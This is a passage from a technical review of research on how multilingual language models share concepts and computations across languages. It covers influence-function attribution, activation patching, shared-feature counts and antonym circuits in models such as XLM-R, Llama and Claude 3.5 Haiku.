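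This is evidence against the idea that a model stores a translation as a single two-way link between an English word and a Mandarin one, but not against a shared concept. A model with a shared concept would still need one mechanism for mapping English to that concept and another for producing Mandarin from it. The reversed documents instead train the mechanisms for mapping Mandarin to the concept and producing English from it. Influence functions may also miss some generalisation across word order.

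### Five languages compete in fine-tuning

Choenni and colleagues ranked examples from five languages together, which avoids the problem of selecting passages in English only. They fine-tuned XLM-R, an older multilingual model, separately on three classification tasks, using 2,000 examples in each language, or 10,000 per task. The first task was to classify whether one sentence follows from another. The second was the paraphrase task, which included the Winarsky example. The datasets for these two tasks consisted of translations. The third task was to classify product reviews as positive or negative, using reviews that customers had written independently in each language.

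The researchers calculated the TracIn score of every training example for 25 correctly classified test items per language. They analysed the 100 highest-scoring examples, a cut-off taken from their retraining test. On the paraphrase task, more than half of these examples came from other languages for every test language except Korean. This held even when they doubled the training data in the test language.

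With equal amounts of data in five languages, a random selection of 100 examples would contain about 80 from languages other than the test language, or 67 after doubling the data in the test language. A share somewhat above half is lower than either of these, so the model could still have favoured the test language. But the share does show that the model was not processing each language in isolation.

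Korean depended most on its own examples and contributed least to other languages. On average, about 13 of the top 100 examples for the paraphrase task were Korean. Only 11 per cent of these, or one or two in the top 100, were entirely in the Korean alphabet. Many sentences in this dataset contain names, and the Korean versions often leave them in Latin letters, as in one about the family of "Danilo Rapadas". Choenni and colleagues suggest that such code-switching may explain the influence, which would support the surface explanation. To judge this, we would need to know what proportion of all the Korean training examples contain Latin letters. If it is also about 89 per cent, the influential examples are typical of the Korean data in this respect.

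XLM-R relied more on training examples in other languages as fine-tuning went on. On both translated datasets, the share of influential examples from the test language began to fall after the second pass through the data. The model may have been moving towards a solution that works for all five languages. But it had already learned from text in these languages during pretraining, so the results show how it used an existing alignment between them and can't show what created that alignment.

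### Translations or different content?

Choenni and colleagues checked how many of the influential examples from other languages were translations of influential examples in the test language. They did this to distinguish whether an influential German example, for instance, repeated what the model had already learned from an influential Spanish example or added something.

| Test language | Share that were translations, sentence-inference task | Share that were translations, paraphrase task |
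|---|---|---|
| German | 60% | 43% |
| English | 59% | 46% |
| Spanish | 58% | 44% |
| French | 62% | 45% |
| Russian | 60% | not included |
| Korean | not included | 31% |

For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, about 40 per cent of the influential examples from other languages had different content from those in the test language. For recognising paraphrases, the share was between 54 and 69 per cent. The researchers speculate that the first task depends mostly on meaning, so the same example is useful in any language, while the second depends more on grammar, so examples in other languages may add something new.

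A German training example counts as "different content" when its Spanish counterpart did not reach the top 100. Because both datasets are translations, the model trained on a Spanish counterpart of every German example. The result therefore can't show that a model learned content from German that was unavailable in Spanish.

The product reviews are better evidence because no review was a translation of another. Predictions in each language relied on examples in that language about 10 per cent more than in the other tasks, but influence between languages was still strong. Translations in the fine-tuning data therefore seem to increase cross-lingual influence but aren't necessary for it. Translations in the pretraining data could still explain why XLM-R's languages were aligned at all.

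Both translated datasets began as English text. Choenni and colleagues suspect that the translated sentences keep some features of the English originals, which makes English look more influential than it would otherwise be. On the paraphrase task, an English training example had slightly more influence on a German test item, on average, than a German training example did (0.256 compared with 0.244). For the product reviews, Spanish most often had the highest average influence.

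Finally, the researchers removed one language from the paraphrase training data and repeated the analysis. The model reached 74 per cent accuracy without Korean and 81 per cent without Spanish. Only 5 per cent of the new top examples for Korean were translations of Korean examples that had ranked highly before, whereas translations should have replaced the missing examples if particular items had taught the model what it needed. Of the examples in other languages that had ranked highly for Korean, only 4 per cent did so again. The corresponding figures for Spanish were 14 and 13 per cent.

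The model could still handle Korean, but the ranking attributed this to almost entirely different examples. Perhaps many examples can teach the same general skill, so it matters little which rank highest. The rankings might also vary between training runs, and repeating the analysis on identical data with a different random seed would show how much. Both possibilities are reasons to trust the broad result, that training data in one language helps the model in others, more than any list of specific examples.

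These were classification tasks with only 125 test items each. Choenni and colleagues expect models to rely less on other languages when generating text, because that requires more knowledge of the particular language.

### Evidence from pretraining since 2023

Later studies have measured parts of the same process during pretraining, usually without scoring individual documents. In one experiment, *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models on 1,834 languages, leaving out English, and varied the share of data from the 25 languages with the most text. As that share rose, the models got better at predicting English. The experiment measured this effect by training models, so the result doesn't depend on the approximations behind an influence score. But the effect combines everything those languages offer, including shared ideas, cognates, names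 and stray English sentences, and all three explanations predict it.

*The Role of Language Imbalance in Cross-lingual Generalisation* (2024) separates out some of the effect of shared tokens. It compares the gradients from a sentence and its translation, using models trained on either equal amounts of two languages or a 90/10 mixture. The table gives the cosine similarities between these gradients, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

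| Languages | Equal amounts | 90/10 mixture |
|---|---|---|
| English and French, shared vocabulary | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| English and French, separate vocabularies | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| English and a copy of English with its own tokens | 0.07 | 0.53 |

Sharing a vocabulary made English and French gradients about three to four times as similar, so a good part of the overlap between these languages depends on shared tokens. However, the copied language shares no tokens with the original, and the two still produced strongly aligned gradients when one version dominated the training data. Common structure can evidently be enough for alignment under some conditions. English and French showed no such increase in alignment, perhaps because their grammar and vocabulary differ in ways that those of a perfect copy do not. The similarities were computed directly from gradients without a curvature correction,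 so they aren't on the same scale as EK-FAC scores.

The study closest to document-level attribution in multilingual pretraining is *Copy First, Translate Later*, in which Körner, Matveev and colleagues (2026) examined word translation. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on nine languages, with English making up half of the data, and saved a checkpoint every 185 million tokens. They did not deliberately add parallel data, but the web text contained some. At each checkpoint, they gave the model five examples of translated words and asked it to translate another.

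At first the model mostly copied, with up to 56 per cent of its answers repeating a word from the prompt between about 7 and 15 billion training tokens. It could already translate some words that look alike in both languages, but shared spelling also led to errors. When asked for the French equivalent of the German *irrtümlich* ("mistaken"), it produced *irréparable*. It first correctly translated between words with no tokens in common at around 11 billion training tokens. By the end of the experiment, before training had converged, it translated 32 per cent of words correctly.

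To see what drives this change, Körner and colleagues used ExPLAIND, which divides the loss on a test item among groups of parameters and training examples. They added constructed parallel text containing the test words to real training batches and estimated whether this text would favour translating a word or copying it. Its influence favoured copying early in training, through the first three layers, and translation later, through layers 6 to 9. The same kind of document can therefore have opposite effects at different stages of training, which an influence score from the finished model can't show.

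ExPLAIND scores don't establish causes, so the researchers also changed the model directly. Halving the parameters responsible for copying in the first three layers reduced copying of the source word and lowered translation accuracy by less than 4 percentage points. In another test, they combined the finished model's lower and upper layers with middle layers from earlier checkpoints. With middle layers from halfway through training, the combined model reached 90 percent of the final accuracy. These layers could already connect the languages before the rest of the model could fully use that connection.

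This sequence resembles the difference Grosse and colleagues found between small and large models, where influence depends on matching words in small models and on something more general in large ones. The sequence supports the surface explanation for the early stages of learning, but suggests that this explanation is incomplete for the later ones. Because the web text contained some translations, the result doesn't distinguish between the remaining two explanations.

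Each of these attribution results also comes from only one type of method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that using a single type may give an incomplete view of how data influences a model, and that someone could choose whichever method supports the conclusion they want.

### Tracing one component to its training data

A score for a whole answer mixes the effects of many parts of the model. To ask where a shared concept came from, researchers would need to trace a particular component. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, do this by changing two parts of the influence calculation. They replace the query's loss with a probe, a measure *f* of how well the component does its job. They also restrict the gradients and the curvature matrix to the component's own parameters:

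influence of *z* on the component = −∇*f*ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

The minus sign is there because a high probe score is good and a high loss is bad.

They tested the method mainly on induction heads. An attention head is a part of a layer that brings in information from earlier tokens, and an induction head uses this to continue a repeated pattern. If "Zorald Pfaff" appears in a text and "Zorald" appears again later, the head makes the model more likely to predict "Pfaff" next. The researchers used four small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, and scored the training data from the period when these heads form.

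They then retrained the models with changes to at most 10 per cent of the examples in that period. Removing the most influential examples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Removing or duplicating random examples had little effect. Many of the most influential examples were repetitive, such as XML code or strings like "AczgAczgAczg". This is stronger evidence than the cross-lingual studies offer, because they tested the ranking by retraining and studied a mechanism that researchers understand.

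It also shows that the heads eventually reached similar strength with or without the influential examples, which such a ranking can miss. The heads kept developing even when the researchers ignored 95 per cent of the training examples during the period in question. Chen and colleagues conclude that the influential examples mostly affect how quickly the heads form, while the training data as a whole produces them.

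Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, extend the approach to behaviour that nobody has traced to a specific circuit. They studied refusals by a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Using a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents activations using a few active features, they found 75 features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. They fitted a linear formula that predicts the model's tendency to refuse from these features. For each of 200 fine-tuning examples, they measured how one training step would change the formula, by changing either the features or the tendency to refuse.

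Fine-tuning without the examples that mainly affected the wrong features improved accuracy by up to 4.5 percentage points over fine-tuning on all of them. The formula predicts the model's behaviour only roughly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusal correctly 69.6 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for always guessing the more common outcome. Its margin over the baseline was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, at 63.9 per cent compared with 50.

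No published study appears to have applied either method to multilingual features, although Chen and colleagues include some preliminary examples for sparse-autoencoder features in general. A study could start with a feature that responds to coldness in both English and Korean. The probe would measure how strongly the feature responds to Korean text about cold things. Ranking training examples by their influence on that measurement would show whether the most influential were translations, mixed-language documents or ordinary Korean text. Retraining without each group would then test the ranking.

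Two known limits of the method would affect this experiment. First, it counts only an example's direct effect on the component's own parameters. If a bilingual web page trained the early layers to send "chagapda" to an existing feature for coldness, the page could be essential and still receive a low score. Second, if shared features develop as induction heads do, removing the highest-ranked translations might delay the feature without preventing it, so the retraining run would have to continue well past the point at which the feature normally appears.

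## Does one meaning activate the same internal features in different languages?

Researchers must find a shared concept, such as a feature that responds to coldness in both English and Korean, before they can trace it to training data. Lindsey and colleagues looked for such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024. They used a method related to the sparse autoencoder to split the model's activations into features, then counted how many features responded to the same text in different languages.

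### Counting shared features

The researchers collected paragraphs on a wide range of topics and used Claude to translate them into French and Chinese. They recorded every feature that became active anywhere in each version. For each paragraph, pair of languages and layer, they then calculated

overlap = (features active in both versions) / (features active in either version)

Suppose an English paragraph activates 200 features in one layer, its French translation activates 180, and 120 features are active for both. Then 260 features are active for at least one version, and the overlap is 120/260, or 46 per cent.

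Any two texts activate some of the same features, because some features respond to things like commas or the start of a sentence. The researchers therefore repeated the calculation with unrelated paragraphs in the same pairs of languages. If an unrelated French paragraph also activated 180 features but shared only 60 with the English one, the baseline would be 60/320, or 19 per cent. The difference between 46 and 19 per cent would come from what a paragraph shares with its translation.

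Features in the first and last layers were highly specific to one language, while those in the middle layers were more often shared between languages. The proportion of shared features was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, more than twice as high according to Anthropic's summary of the research. The difference between the models was especially large for English with Chinese and French with Chinese, the pairs that use different scripts.

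A paragraph and its translation also share names, dates and numerals, which unrelated paragraphs mostly don't, so the baseline doesn't rule out the surface explanation. But if shared tokens caused most of the overlap, it should be highest in the first layers, where features are closest to the tokens. The surface explanation also doesn't obviously explain the large improvement between languages with different scripts. Translation alignment explains it better, because a larger model can learn more correspondences from the translations in its training data. With only two models to compare, though, it's hard to say how much of the difference is due to size.

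### Grammar in 23 languages

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for shared features by studying grammatical categories such as number, gender and tense, rather than by comparing translated paragraphs. They used two models with 8 billion parameters: Llama 3, trained mostly on English, and Aya 23, which its developers designed for 23 languages. For each category and language, they trained a simple classifier to detect the category from the model's middle-layer activations. They then used a sparse autoencoder to find the 32 features that most affected each classifier.

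For some categories, up to half of these features were the same across languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 of the languages that mark grammatical gender. Shared names and numerals probably don't explain the overlap, because the classifiers detected grammatical categories, which languages often mark in unrelated ways. For example, English usually forms a plural with "-s", while Turkish uses "-ler" or "-lar". The overlap was about as high in Llama 3 as in Aya, so it doesn't seem to require training data balanced between languages.

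The autoencoder may have inflated the measured overlap. The researchers trained it mostly on English text, so it may have few features for grammar that occurs only in other languages. They checked that it could also reconstruct activations from other languages, which makes this less of a concern.

Next, they switched off the features that were influential in at least two languages. The classifiers for Llama 3 were then right only 61 per cent of the time on average, which is close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of these features lowered accuracy to 64 per cent. A fairly small set of features therefore carried most of the information the classifiers used.

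The classifiers aren't part of the model, so this doesn't show that the model uses these features. To test that, the researchers set a single feature to a high value while Llama 3 translated sentences between English, French, German and Turkish. If the feature represented the past tense, for instance, a sentence in the present tense should be translated into the past tense. Changing one feature was often enough to produce the expected change, and it rarely affected the other categories.

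This is good evidence that some grammatical features meet the working definition of abstraction, but the method was not reliable. For some categories, changing a single feature often failed, and some translations became nonsense. The researchers had to adjust the strength of the change for each category and language. Some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on what the model wrote, so the model may use one set of features to detect a category and another to produce it.

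### Changing the concept and the language separately

Dumas and colleagues copied whole activations from one prompt to another, so their results don't depend on how an autoencoder divides activations into features. They worked mainly with Llama 2 7B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt gives five translated words as examples, then a sixth word to translate.

In the first experiment, a source prompt asks for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and a target prompt asks for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". The researchers ran the model on the source prompt and saved the activation of the final token at one layer. They then ran it on the target prompt, replaced the activation at the same layer and position with the saved one, and let the model finish. The answer depended on the layer:

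| Layer of the copied activation | Most likely answer |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "Book" in Italian |

Up to layer 11, the copied activation makes no difference because the final token's activation doesn't yet contain anything specific to the source task. From layer 12, the copied activation contains the instruction to answer in Italian but not the word to translate, so the model answers in Italian but still uses the target prompt's concept, "lemon". By layer 17, the copied activation contains both the instruction and the source prompt's word. This pattern held on average over 200 pairs of prompts.

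*Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports a similar order. At layers 15 and 16, inserting activations from unrelated text moved the output towards an English reference translation as much as inserting activations from the matching text. The matching activations had a greater effect only from layer 17. This order may not hold for every task, since Dumas and colleagues mention a study of factual recall that found the opposite.

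The first experiment changed the language without changing the concept. To change only the concept and get "book" in Chinese, Dumas and colleagues replaced the activation of the word to be translated, instead of the final token, from a chosen layer onward. When they started at layer 15 or earlier, the model usually answered with the Chinese word for "book". After that the replacement came too late, because the final token had already picked up the concept "lemon".

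This result could mean that the model has a concept of "book" that is independent of language, or that it has a German version of the concept and a rule for translating German into Chinese. To test which, the researchers averaged the activations for "book" from five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages, and inserted the average. Any part of the concept common to all five keeps its full strength in the average, while each language-specific part shrinks to a fifth of its strength. If there is no common part, the average is a blend of five versions, and a rule for translating German should work poorly on it.

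The averaged activation made the Chinese word for "book" more probable than an activation from a single language did. Averaging over different prompts in the same two languages gave no such increase, so the improvement came from combining languages. Dumas and colleagues found the same improvement in several other models, including one with 70 billion parameters. They also had the model define the averaged concept, and its definitions were at least about as good as those it wrote when given the word itself.

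The averaging result calls for caution for two reasons. First, Chinese was both one of the five input languages and the language of the answer, so the average contained a trace of the Chinese word. Second, a blend of language-specific vectors might still be useful, which would weaken the argument. If an activation can hold all five versions at a fifth of their strength, five separate translation rules could each favour the same Chinese word. Dumas and colleagues compare the improvement to a majority vote among language-independent representations, but language-specific representations could produce a similar improvement.

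The concepts were also simple. Dumas and colleagues didn't test words like the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods), which has no single-word equivalent in many languages.

### When does the shared space form?

The experiments in *When Meanings Meet* avoid the problem of the Chinese input by averaging each concept over up to 42 language pairs, excluding English and both languages of the target prompt. The researchers applied the test to 256 pairs of nouns at 26 checkpoints of EuroLLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 4 trillion tokens.

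For most language pairs, inserting the average was about as accurate as asking the model to translate the word normally, or more accurate. This was already true early in training. The first checkpoint came after roughly 48 billion tokens, about 1 per cent of the total, so the test can't show how the shared space developed before then.

The researchers also tested whether the model first develops separate concepts for each language and later merges them, and concluded that separate concepts do not form much earlier than shared ones. They took activations from prompts in which the model only had to copy an English word. If English concepts formed first, these activations should have worked better than the multilingual average at early checkpoints. They did when the answer was in English, but when it was in Chinese or Russian, they worked no better than the average and sometimes worse.

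Native speakers of the output languages then checked the answers and found that some of the apparent improvement had other causes. The French word "avocat" means both "lawyer" and "avocado". The model normally translated it as "avocado", but with the averaged activation it answered "attorney", the dataset's answer. Few other languages use one word for both, so averaging removes the ambiguity. The average also made the model less likely to copy a French word that exists in English with a different meaning. For example, it translated "tour" as "tower" instead of repeating "tour".

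Neither change means that the model got better at translating, and some of the improvement that Dumas and colleagues found may have the same explanation. But the "avocat" result is still what we'd expect if the activations represent the meaning as well as the word. If the average contained only traces of several words, it would be harder to explain why the output so clearly reflects their shared meaning.

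The quality of the shared space varied by language and word frequency. Inserting the average helped most when the answer was in English, less in Chinese and least in Russian. For the rarest French and Spanish words, it caused more errors than normal translation into English did. A model may therefore have a good shared representation of a common word like "book" but a poor one of a rare word.

The translation-alignment explanation also predicts an early shared space in EuroLLM, because its developers included translated text throughout training. The researchers found weaker evidence of a shared space in OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on an English corpus that probably contained some text in other languages by accident. In OLMo 2, unlike in EuroLLM, activations from the English copying task generally worked better than the multilingual average, especially early in training.

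Shared representations don't seem to require a dominant language in the training data. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained with different proportions of English and found shared representations even when no language dominated.

### Do newer models share more?

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They counted neurons, defined as single rows or columns of a parameter matrix, instead of features. They considered a neuron related to a language if removing it noticeably changed the model's output for text in that language. They called a neuron shared if it was related to all six languages tested (English, Chinese, Thai, Swahili, French and German) and called the rest exclusive.

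Each group made up only about 0.3 per cent of a model's neurons. The ratio of shared to exclusive neurons rose from one generation to the next, for example from Qwen 1.5 to Qwen 2 and Qwen 2.5 at the same size. Within such sets of similar models, the ratio also rose with performance on multilingual tests, with an average correlation of 0.92. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears, because the Qwen set above has only three models.

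The researchers then removed the neurons and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. In older models such as Qwen 1.5, a shared neuron mattered about as much as an exclusive one. In Qwen 2.5, removing the shared neurons often raised perplexity by several orders of magnitude more than removing the exclusive ones. Removing the same number of random neurons had almost no effect in any model they compared.

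Chen, Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the emergence of "abstract thought", which goes further than the evidence. A neuron can be essential in every language without having anything to do with meaning. It might keep activations within a workable range or mark the start of a text, and removing it would then damage the model's predictions in all six languages.

The definition of "exclusive" is also a problem because it includes any neuron that isn't related to all six languages. A neuron that matters for every language except Swahili would count as exclusive in five languages. The ratio could therefore be rising because newer models have extended neurons that several languages already shared to Swahili or Thai, rather than because they have replaced separate neurons for each language with shared ones. That would still be an increase in sharing, but a smaller change than the terms suggest.

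Counts of language-specific neurons can also be misleading. In the models studied in *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026), the languages began to align relatively early in training, but the number of these neurons tended to rise as training continued. The researchers therefore question whether these counts measure alignment at all. A model could develop more shared concepts and more specialised vocabulary at the same time.

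These studies all suggest that more capable models share more between languages, but they measure different things. The feature overlap in Haiku is the more direct evidence about meaning, while the neuron study covers many more models.

### Language is visible in every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, recovered information about the language of the text from the activations of all 16 layers of Llama 3.2 1B. They use "features" to mean any such information. The model's middle layers therefore still carry information about the language, although the results so far might suggest that they discard it and keep only the meaning.

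Researchers took 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French. They represented each sentence by the average activation of its tokens and calculated a central point for each language. In the first, middle and last layers, at least 98 per cent of sentences were closest to the central point of their own language. They also trained a classifier to distinguish 200 language varieties. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy for which 1 is perfect, was 0.91 in the first layer and never fell below about 0.88.

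Llama 3.2 1B seems to assign a language even to sentences that don't have a definite one. "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week") is correct in both Portuguese and Spanish. The model's representations of sentences like this started closer to Portuguese but moved towards Spanish from the fourth layer.

None of this rules out shared concepts, as Martins and Dunn acknowledge. In the earlier example, the activations were (3, 1, 0) for English and (3, 0, 1) for Korean. A classifier could tell the languages apart perfectly from the last two numbers, even though the first, which represents coldness, is identical. Likewise, the three central points are averages over the same content, so they differ only in what is specific to each language. A sentence could share almost all of its representation with its translation and still be closest to its own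 language's central point.

The result shows that the model does not simply translate everything into a purely language-free code. It also matters for influence, because if the language parts of two activations are large, they make up more of each activation's length, and the overlap in the concept part counts for less when a method scales gradients to equal length.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to study the same model. Of about 2 million features, 540 were specific to one of 15 languages, mostly in the middle to late layers. Features shared by at least nine of the languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers. Suppressing the features for one language mainly made the model worse at predicting that language. Strengthening them could make the model switch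 to that language, though the text sometimes became incoherent.

So information about language is present throughout the model, but features dedicated to one language are more common in its later layers. The count of 540 includes only features active on more than 10 per cent of the tokens in a language. This criterion finds features that respond to Korean text in general, but would miss one that responds only to the Korean word for "cold". The model could therefore have a separate feature for coldness in every language, so the count doesn't show that almost all other features are shared.

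Some apparent effects of language may be effects of script. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) describes earlier evidence that writing a language in Latin letters instead of its own script activates a largely different set of language features. Such text is rare in training data, so the difference may be partly due to unfamiliarity. Serbian allows a fairer comparison because people normally write it in both Cyrillic and Latin letters. Martins and Dunn's classifier results also suggest that script matters. The classifier identified Thai, the only language in the dataset that uses the Thai script, almost perfectly. It scored only 0.74 to 0.77 on Hindi, which shares a script with several of the other languages.

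### Why matching meanings are not enough

Feature overlap shows which features become active, but not how the model uses them. Suppose two models both activate the same feature for smallness when they read "small", "petit" or the Korean equivalent. The first finds opposites with one mechanism that it uses in every language, while the second has a separate list of opposites for each language. Both could have equally high overlap on a paragraph and its translation. But learning a new opposite from an English document could help the first model in Korean, while the second might add the pair only to its English list.

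Translated text is also where the translation-alignment explanation most easily accounts for the results. A model that had learned only to match equivalent expressions should show high overlap between a paragraph and its translation. The same explanation can account for results from patching experiments that use word translation. Writing a definition is a somewhat harder test, because the model has to use the concept for something other than naming it in another language.

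Some evidence suggests that a model's representations of different languages can become more similar without its answers becoming more consistent. *Alignment without Transfer* (2026) tracked both during pretraining, measuring consistency by how similarly a model ranked the possible answers to the same question in two languages. For languages with the same script, consistency reached about 0.75 to 0.80 after 2 billion tokens and then hardly changed. For languages with different scripts, it improved by only 0.04 to 0.07. Meanwhile, alignment between the representations continued to develop throughout pretraining, and factual accuracy improved substantially. If better alignment automatically led to more shared computation, the answers should also have become more consistent.

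A stricter test is to replace one step of a computation, such as "find the opposite", and check whether the answer changes to match the new step in every language.

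## Are the computations shared, or only the representations?

A model can use a shared representation with a separate list of opposites for each language because its activations also carry information about the language. In the "Ice is cold" example, the activations were (3, 1, 0) for English and (3, 0, 1) for Korean. Suppose a neuron adds the first number (coldness) to three times the third (Korean), subtracts 4, and outputs zero if the result is negative. It outputs 2 for Korean and 0 for English. A second neuron that used the second number (English) in place of the third would output 2 for English and 0 for Korean. A model with such neurons would start from a shared representation of coldness but use different parameters in each language to find its opposite.

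When a neuron of this kind outputs zero, the gradients for its incoming and outgoing weights are also zero, so an English document about opposites would not influence the Korean answer through the Korean neuron.

### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gives the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They used a replacement model, which substitutes 30 million trained features for Haiku's multilayer perceptrons. The substitution is imperfect, so for each prompt they add a correction for the error. They can then calculate how much each feature contributes to later features and to the answer. They record these contributions in an attribution graph, prune it to the most important features, and group similar features by hand.

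The three graphs look very similar. Features for smallness become active on the word "small" or its equivalent, and features for oppositeness become active just before the answer. Together they activate features for largeness. Other features track the language, for example by responding to an opening quotation mark in French text. These features help select the French word "grand" over its English or Chinese equivalent.

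Of the 27 features in the groups that the researchers considered multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. A feature can be active without contributing enough to survive the pruning, so Haiku seems to have mostly the same features available in each language but rely on them to different degrees. Because the count includes only groups that already looked multilingual, it doesn't show how much of the whole computation the languages share.

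### Changing one part at a time

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Haiku. The researchers tested this hypothesis by editing Haiku's own activations, suppressing one group of features and adding another. They had chosen and labelled the groups before measuring the effects.

| Part | Edit | Where | Answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Replace "antonym" with "synonym" | Final token, middle layers | A synonym of "small" in the language of the prompt |
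| Operand | Replace "small" with "hot" | The word "small" or its equivalent, early layers | The opposite of "hot" in the language of the prompt |
| Output language | Replace the features for one language with those for another | Final token, first few layers | The opposite of "small" in the new language |

The synonym and "hot" features came from English prompts, but they led Haiku to answer the French prompt with a suitable French word, and the same edits worked in Chinese. If Haiku used a separate set of features for French, the English ones should have had no effect or should have led to an English word. These edits provide causal evidence, which feature overlap does not. In the first edit, the features for largeness also weakened while those earlier in the circuit stayed the same, as expected if the "antonym" features help cause the step from small to large.

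In the synonym edit, however, the researchers added the synonym features at six times their strength in an ordinary synonym prompt. An edit that strong could work through side effects that never occur in normal use. That explanation is somewhat less likely because the answer switched from an antonym to a synonym at about four times the natural strength in all three languages, and side effects would have no obvious reason to appear at the same point in each. But the need for so much strength suggests that other parts of the model also help determine the operation.

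The edits show that the languages share the inputs to the step that finds the opposite, but not necessarily the step itself. Haiku could have a separate list of opposites for each language, with every list taking the shared "antonym" and "small" features as its input. Replacing "small" with "hot" would then lead the French list to "froid" and the Chinese list to its own word for "cold", so the edit would still succeed. The multilingual features for largeness are evidence against separate lists, because a French list could lead straight to "grand" without them. To settle the question, we would need to know how the model gets from small to large.

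### The attention step

The method could not show this connection in the circuit. An attention head scores each earlier token and brings in more information from the tokens with the highest scores. The "antonym" features seem to act mainly by changing these scores. The replacement model copies Haiku's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, so the graph shows that information moved between tokens but not why.

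*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) partly fills this gap. An attention score depends on the activation at the current token and the activation at an earlier token. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs of features, and the researchers can list the pairs that contribute most.

When they applied this to the French prompt, a small set of heads linked small to large. These heads responded to features for "opposite" at the current token and features for adjectives at the earlier one. Suppressing the "opposite" features made "grand" much less likely, and Haiku favoured "petit" itself or rough synonyms such as "faible" ("weak"). Suppressing the adjective features had a similar but smaller effect. The heads therefore seem to reverse the adjective's meaning when the "opposite" features are active.

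This example is only in French. If the same heads carried the connection in English and Chinese, that would show the languages share the step as well as its inputs. It's also unclear how typical the antonym circuit is. Lindsey and colleagues saw shared features at the centre of the other simple multilingual prompts they examined, but they estimate that their graphs give a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their examples as proof that such mechanisms exist, not as a representative sample.

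### The same task, neuron by neuron

The features in Haiku come from a network trained to imitate part of the model, so some of the apparent sharing could be a product of that network's training. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* by tracing the model's own neurons. They repeated the antonym task with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using six words (big, small, fast, slow, hot and cold) in nine languages. For each of the 54 prompts, they kept the neurons that contributed at least 0.5 per cent of the combined score of the five most likely next tokens.

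They then looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the word, on the language, or on the scale to which the word belongs, such as temperature. They calculated the probability that a neuron contributes more to a random prompt of one kind than to a random prompt of any other kind. One neuron in layer 16 scored 1 for "hot", meaning that it contributed more to each of the nine prompts about "hot", in languages including English, Hindi and Arabic, than to any of the other 45. A neuron in layer 14 separated temperature words from words for size and speed equally well.

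There were tens of neurons for words and scales, and hundreds for languages. The word neurons were in the early and middle layers, and the scale neurons only in the middle ones. Language neurons occurred throughout the model, with a large peak in the final layers. Haiku has roughly the same arrangement, although the two models come from different companies and the researchers used different methods.

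The replication was only partial. Arora and colleagues found no single neuron that represented "opposite" on every prompt and none that controlled the output language by itself. They also report no edits for this task, so the result doesn't show that changing the "hot" neuron would change the answer in all nine languages. Their method may have missed an "opposite" neuron because it treats attention patterns as fixed. A neuron that worked by redirecting attention, as the "antonym" features in Haiku seem to, could get a low score however important it was.

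### Where languages need different steps

*The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares a task that, like finding an opposite, is much the same in English and Chinese with one in which the two languages differ.

In the first task, a model reads "Susan and Mary went to the bar. Susan gave a drink to" and has to predict "Mary". Earlier work on GPT-2 had identified a circuit for this in which some attention heads detect the repeated name, others reduce attention to it, and a third group copies the remaining name. BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, used nearly the same heads for the same roles in English and Chinese, even though the Chinese prompts had Chinese names. How often each head was highly active in English had a correlation of 0.72 with how often it was highly active in Chinese. The same measure gave 0.48 between this task and an unrelated one, both in English,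 so some of the overlap comes from heads that are useful for many tasks.

GPT-2, which was trained on English, and a model of the same size trained on Chinese learned very similar circuits. The structure of the task can evidently lead models to learn the same algorithm without translations in their training data. But the two models have no parameters in common, so their similarity doesn't explain why a multilingual model would use a single copy of the algorithm for both languages.

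The second task was to continue a sentence like "Now I walk. Yesterday I also". The English verb needs a past-tense form, while the Chinese verb stays the same. In Qwen2-0.5B, the attention heads that bring in the right verb were important in both languages, but the last few multilayer perceptrons mattered only in English. Without them, the rate at which the correct form was the model's top prediction fell from 58 to 18 per cent in English, but only from 25 to 24 per cent in Chinese. The model therefore uses the same components for the part of the task that both languages need, and extra ones for English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* also places language-specific processing in the later layers.

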